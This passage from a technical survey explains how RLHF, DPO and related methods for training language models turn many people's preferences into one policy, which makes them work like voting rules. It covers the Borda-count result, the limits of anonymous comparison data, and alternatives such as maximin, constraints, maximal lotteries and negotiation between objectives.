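As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which gradually reduces the influence of past weights. At each step the agent updates the weights as before, then mixes the result with the current generation's weights, using a parameter $\eta$ to set the share that comes from the past. In a test, the agent's preferences shifted over ten steps from immediate play to playing once every ten steps. With $\eta = 1$, the agent played once and then worked forever, which was worth 3.200 by the standards of the first step. With $\eta = 0$, it played for five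 steps before settling into the new pattern, worth 2.635. With $\eta = 0.98$, it played once, worked for 50 steps and then played every tenth step, worth 3.198.

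## Language models trained on merged human preferences

A company that trains a language model on people's judgements has thousands of principals, and its data often do not record who made which judgement. The model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action. People disagree about which answers are good, but most of them get the same model, so training has to merge many reward functions into one policy. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formula a developer minimises in training then works as a voting rule, whether or not the developer thinks of it as one.

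### From comparisons to a policy

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A network called a reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

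A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The developer fits the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, then trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, the KL term measures how far the new model has moved away from it, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. If the new model could produce any distribution over answers, the best one would be

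$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses this formula to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as who made the judgement. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often.

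When a Bradley–Terry model is at its best fit, no small change to an answer's score makes the data more likely. Each answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An answer with a higher score has better predicted odds against every opponent, so the scores and the win rates rank the answers in the same order.

Suppose 60 per cent of people hold reward 1 in the running example, 40 per cent hold reward 2, and nobody makes mistakes. A then wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, C wins 50 per cent and B wins 40 per cent. These figures are the same whether c is 7 or 4, because each group ranks C second either way. The fit therefore puts A first, even though C has a higher average reward than A when c is 7.

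Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Information about the Pell Grant, a scheme for low-income students, is a slight nuisance to rich students and extremely valuable to poor ones. If it is worth −1 to the rich and 20 to the poor, and 80 per cent of users are rich, its average value is 3.2. Yet four in five comparisons favour answers that leave it out, so the trained chatbot mentions it less.

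Under mild conditions, the Borda count and the average give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Pooled comparisons are therefore a sound basis for training when disagreement is only noise of this kind.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Each person gives a colour one point for every colour they rank below it. Red wins with seven points to blue's six, although three of the five people prefer blue.

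| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five prefer blue to red and blue would win if green were removed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons. After RLHF, the model almost always answered "red" when the data included green, and "blue" when they did not.

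It is less clear that red is the wrong answer. If the three people who favour blue rate it at 10 and red at 9, while the other two rate red at 10 and blue at 0, red's average is 9.4 and blue's is 6. If the three instead rate red at 1, its average falls to 4.6 and blue is better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the Borda count gives the same result in both, as does a majority vote.

People who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the three falsely say they prefer green to red, red's total falls to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

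Another weakness is that the result depends on which answers the developer happens to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. The paper also estimates the rewards behind 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them, and the top choice for 136.

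### Why the average reward cannot be recovered

Anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to work out the average reward, so a better method of fitting the reward model would not solve the problem. Suppose one answer wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with another. This could happen if everyone prefers it slightly, by 0.2, or if nine people in ten prefer it by 0.45 and the tenth prefers the other by 6. The average difference in reward is about +0.20 in the first case and −0.19 in the second.

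Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the average is unrecoverable when people answer without error. Shirali and colleagues extend this to any model in which the chance of preferring an answer changes continuously with its reward. One of their proofs goes as follows:

1. Take any population, and multiply everyone's rewards by a large number $\gamma$.
2. Add people who are indifferent between all answers, until the original population is only $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average reward is now what it was at the start.
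3. As $\gamma$ grows, nearly all the comparisons come from indifferent people, so the data look more and more like coin tosses.
4. The same is true of a population whose average ranks the answers in the opposite order. An algorithm that works with a fixed number of comparisons for a given average reward cannot distinguish the two, and can only guess.

This argument holds only if rewards have no upper limit. If a developer knew that nobody's preference could exceed a certain strength, a large enough margin of victory would show which answer has the higher average reward.

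A similar loss of information occurs even when everybody agrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats the questions a model receives as voters and its strategies for solving them as candidates. A model that cannot tell which questions need which strategy has to choose one strategy for a whole group of questions. Comparisons show how often a strategy gives the better answer, but not how much better that answer is. A strategy that wastes a little effort on easy questions but solves the hard ones may therefore lose the vote. In the worst case, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best available model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues argue that training on comparisons therefore tends to suppress habits such as backtracking, which often looks unnecessary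 but makes reasoning more robust.

### What extra data would repair

Knowing which comparisons come from the same person helps, even if that person stays anonymous. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements by the same person to estimate how much people's reward differences vary, and correct DPO for that variation. The correction is approximate. They also prove that no standard estimator can learn even this variation from comparisons that aren't grouped by person.

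If every type of user judges every pair of answers, the average can be recovered exactly. The method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. When $\Delta_u$ is the reward difference for type $u$, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours the first answer are

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

which depend only on the sum of the differences. For example, suppose three types have differences of 4, −1 and −1. The pooled comparisons are almost evenly split, with 50.7 per cent for the first answer. The types agree only 8 per cent of the time, but 88 per cent of those verdicts favour the first answer, which correctly reflects the total of +2. The cost is that the developer throws away the other 92 per cent of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that finds the right policy has to discard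 every disagreement.

The method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Using unanimous verdicts raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent, and DPO's from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. A less wasteful alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, but this requires training and storing more models.

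The average of several people's reward functions depends on the unit used to measure each one. The Bradley–Terry model sets that unit by how consistently a person chooses, so it fits larger rewards to the answers of someone who chooses carefully than to those of someone who cares just as much but clicks carelessly. Averaging those rewards gives the careful person more influence.

A developer who cannot collect more data can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used a public dataset in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

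| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its range of possible scores penalises answers on which the two kinds of judgement conflict. The method has to assume a shape for the distribution of scores, because anonymous data cannot determine it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models here and did not train a chatbot on them.

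### Six ways to combine the preferences

Other methods change how training combines the preferences. They differ in the inputs they require and in whether they produce a single policy for everyone.

| Mechanism | What somebody has to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, added up | Weights | One policy for each choice of weights, or one that takes them as input |
| Maximin over groups | A common scale and zero for the groups' rewards | One fixed policy |
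| Constraints on some objectives | Minimum levels, and weights for the other objectives | One fixed policy for each choice |
| Maximal lottery | Nothing beyond the comparisons | One fixed policy, sometimes random |
| Resolving conflicting gradients | Weights | One policy for each choice of weights |
| Negotiation between objectives | Weights | One policy for each choice of weights |

The simplest alternative is to train a separate reward model for each objective and maximise a weighted sum of their scores. As a useful side effect, the KL penalty removes the sudden jumps of ordinary weighted sums. Suppose c is 4 in the running example, the original model chooses A, B and C equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. Raising the weight on reward 1 from 0.49 to 0.51 then raises the probability of A from 38 to 46 per cent.

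Some methods avoid training a new model for every weighting. Rewarded Soups trains one model for each reward and averages their parameters, while Rewards-in-Context writes the desired rewards into the prompt.

Another common shortcut is to add up the weighted DPO losses for the separate objectives instead of the rewards. If both objectives label the same pairs of answers, this is equivalent to pooling the two sets of labels in proportion to the weights. The Borda result then applies, with the weights as shares of the vote. A weight of 0.8 on a loss is therefore not equivalent to a weight of 0.8 on the reward.

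*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the population contains hidden groups with different rewards. The method alternates between estimating which group each judgement came from and refitting each group's reward. It then trains one policy to maximize the return of the worst-off group.

Chakraborty and colleagues use film reviews written by GPT-2, an early language model, to show how a single reward can neglect a minority's preferences. The majority wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and did not care about tone. A model trained on one reward pooled from both groups wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. They also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses under a single reward, which is higher for groups that are smaller or have more unusual preferences.

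Maximin needs a meaningful zero for each group's reward, but comparisons cannot supply one, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards does not change its choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only rules for combining rewards that are unaffected by such shifts are weighted sums plus a constant. To use maximin, the developer therefore has to choose the zeros, for instance by measuring each group's gains over the original model.

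A developer can instead require a minimum level of safety and maximise helpfulness subject to that minimum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies the usual way of training such a model, which gives each constrained objective a multiplier that acts as a temporary weight. The multiplier rises when the model is below the minimum and falls when the model exceeds it.

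During training, the model and the multipliers can cycle around the solution without settling on it. In the simplest example, one player chooses $x$ to raise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to lower it. With steps of 0.1, they are about 145 times as far from the solution after 1,000 rounds as at the start. The average over all rounds may still be close to the solution, but a developer releases the final model. Li and colleagues therefore predict the next step for both the model and the multipliers and use the prediction to update each, which damps the cycling.

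Some developers publish codes of conduct that rank their models' objectives instead of weighting them, for example by putting safety above helpfulness. Requiring a minimum level of safety is closer to such a ranking than giving safety a fixed weight.

**Maximal lotteries.** Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose choosing a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat in a majority vote. Let $M_{ab}$ be the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A lottery $\pi$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $\pi'$,

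$$\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\, M_{ab}\, \pi'(b) \ge 0.$$

If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the five-person example, that answer is blue, whether or not green is included. If three people's preferences form a cycle, in which each colour beats one rival and loses to the other, the lottery gives each colour a one-third chance.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, finds such lotteries when indifferent people choose at random. The method treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the answer that people prefer. Trained with a method of this family, Gemma 2 2B almost always chose blue in the five-person example and chose each colour about a third of the time in the cycle. When trained with RLHF, it settled on one arbitrary colour in the cycle.

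A maximal lottery does not necessarily give each group a share of the outcomes. In the running example, with 60 per cent of people behind reward 1, it always picks A, even when c is 7. It does have a good worst-case guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by how far their average utility can fall below the best achievable. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, while RLHF's is exponentially worse in some settings, and its shortfall has no limit if the pairs of answers are not drawn independently.

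A training step follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network improves the loss fastest. When two objectives have opposed gradients, a step along their weighted sum may help one objective and harm the other. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the weighted sum and adjusts the step towards the objective that would otherwise improve least. Without a cap, this correction can favour the objective the user cares about less, so the method limits each objective's contribution to the correction to the weight the user gave that objective.

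Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the better summary was also longer, so quality conflicted with brevity. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, the new method improved both, while two weighted-loss methods generally improved quality but reduced brevity. Results were more mixed in safety tests judged by GPT-5.1, where the new method won between 43 and 79 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the weights and the rival method.

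**Negotiation between objectives.** Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that training can get stuck if no objective is ever allowed to get temporarily worse. For each word or part of a word the model produces, their method estimates an advantage under every objective, meaning how much better than expected the choice was. If a choice is bad for one objective but good for the others combined, the method reduces the penalty from that one objective.

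With only two objectives, "the others combined" is just the other objective. Suppose a choice has an advantage of 0.5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. An equally weighted sum gives −0.75 and discourages the choice. At the setting that scored best in Tan and colleagues' tests, the method almost removes the −2, which gives about +0.25 and encourages the choice. They prove that this effect fades as training settles, assuming that the estimated advantages become less variable. They accept that it might otherwise last a long time.

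### Whether the gains move the Pareto front

The true Pareto front depends on the rewards and on what the network can express, so no training method can move it. Each "Pareto frontier" in these papers is a curve through one method's results at five or six weightings. A method whose curve lies further out has come closer to the true front.

If training were exact, varying the weights on a sum of rewards would reach every Pareto-optimal compromise, because a language model can randomise. So when another method beats the weighted sum on every objective, training on the weighted sum did not reach the optimum. The gain is useful, but it comes from better optimisation and does not show how much each objective should count.

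Chen and colleagues' theorem supports this reading. Wherever their method settles, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is also zero. The method can still reach a better one of these points, or reach it sooner. On the summaries, its curve was the outermost for both models. In the safety tests with a high weight on harmlessness, it lost a little harmlessness and gained much more helpfulness, which may only be a move along the front.

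Tan and colleagues' results also include both a joint improvement and a trade-off. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on both reward models when trained with their method than with three other multi-objective methods. But in a test with humour and helpfulness, raising the setting that controls leniency from 0.01 to 0.05 increased humour from 0.97 to 1.69 and lowered helpfulness from 1.71 to 0.83. The total changed only from 2.68 to 2.52, so this setting acts much like a hidden weight.

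### Whether reward models can stand in for people

Tan and colleagues measured harmlessness with a reward model and with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as a judge. The two measures ranked the safety of the trained models in opposite orders. The reward model gave 1.12 to a model trained on a single objective and 0.18 to the negotiated one, while the judge gave them 8.71 and 9.28. A front drawn with one measure may therefore look quite different with the other, and neither measure is a human judgment. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as reliable as its reward models, and that real progress is hard to distinguish from overfitting to them.

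These experiments provide limited evidence from people. Chen and colleagues based their quality scores on human judgements of summaries that they had kept out of training, but they measured brevity by length and safety with other models. Shirali and colleagues' fine-tuning test used simulated users, and the colour experiments used simulated voters. Those simulations can confirm that a method follows a given rule, but they cannot show that real users would be happier with the result.

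### What survives in neural networks

Most of the exact results assume a policy can assign any probabilities to its answers. A real network sets these probabilities through shared parameters, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. Li and colleagues prove that their constrained method reaches the optimum when it can choose any distribution, but for networks they prove only that it gets close, with a gap that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

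Chen and colleagues' guarantee applies to the non-convex losses of neural networks if those losses are smooth. But it only ensures reaching a point where no small change improves every objective at once, and a much better policy may exist further away.

The Borda theorem is idealised too, since it assumes that the reward model can give any score to any answer. A network that gives similar answers similar scores may depart from the Borda count, and the results could be better or worse. In the small colour experiments, though, the trained models matched the theorem's prediction.
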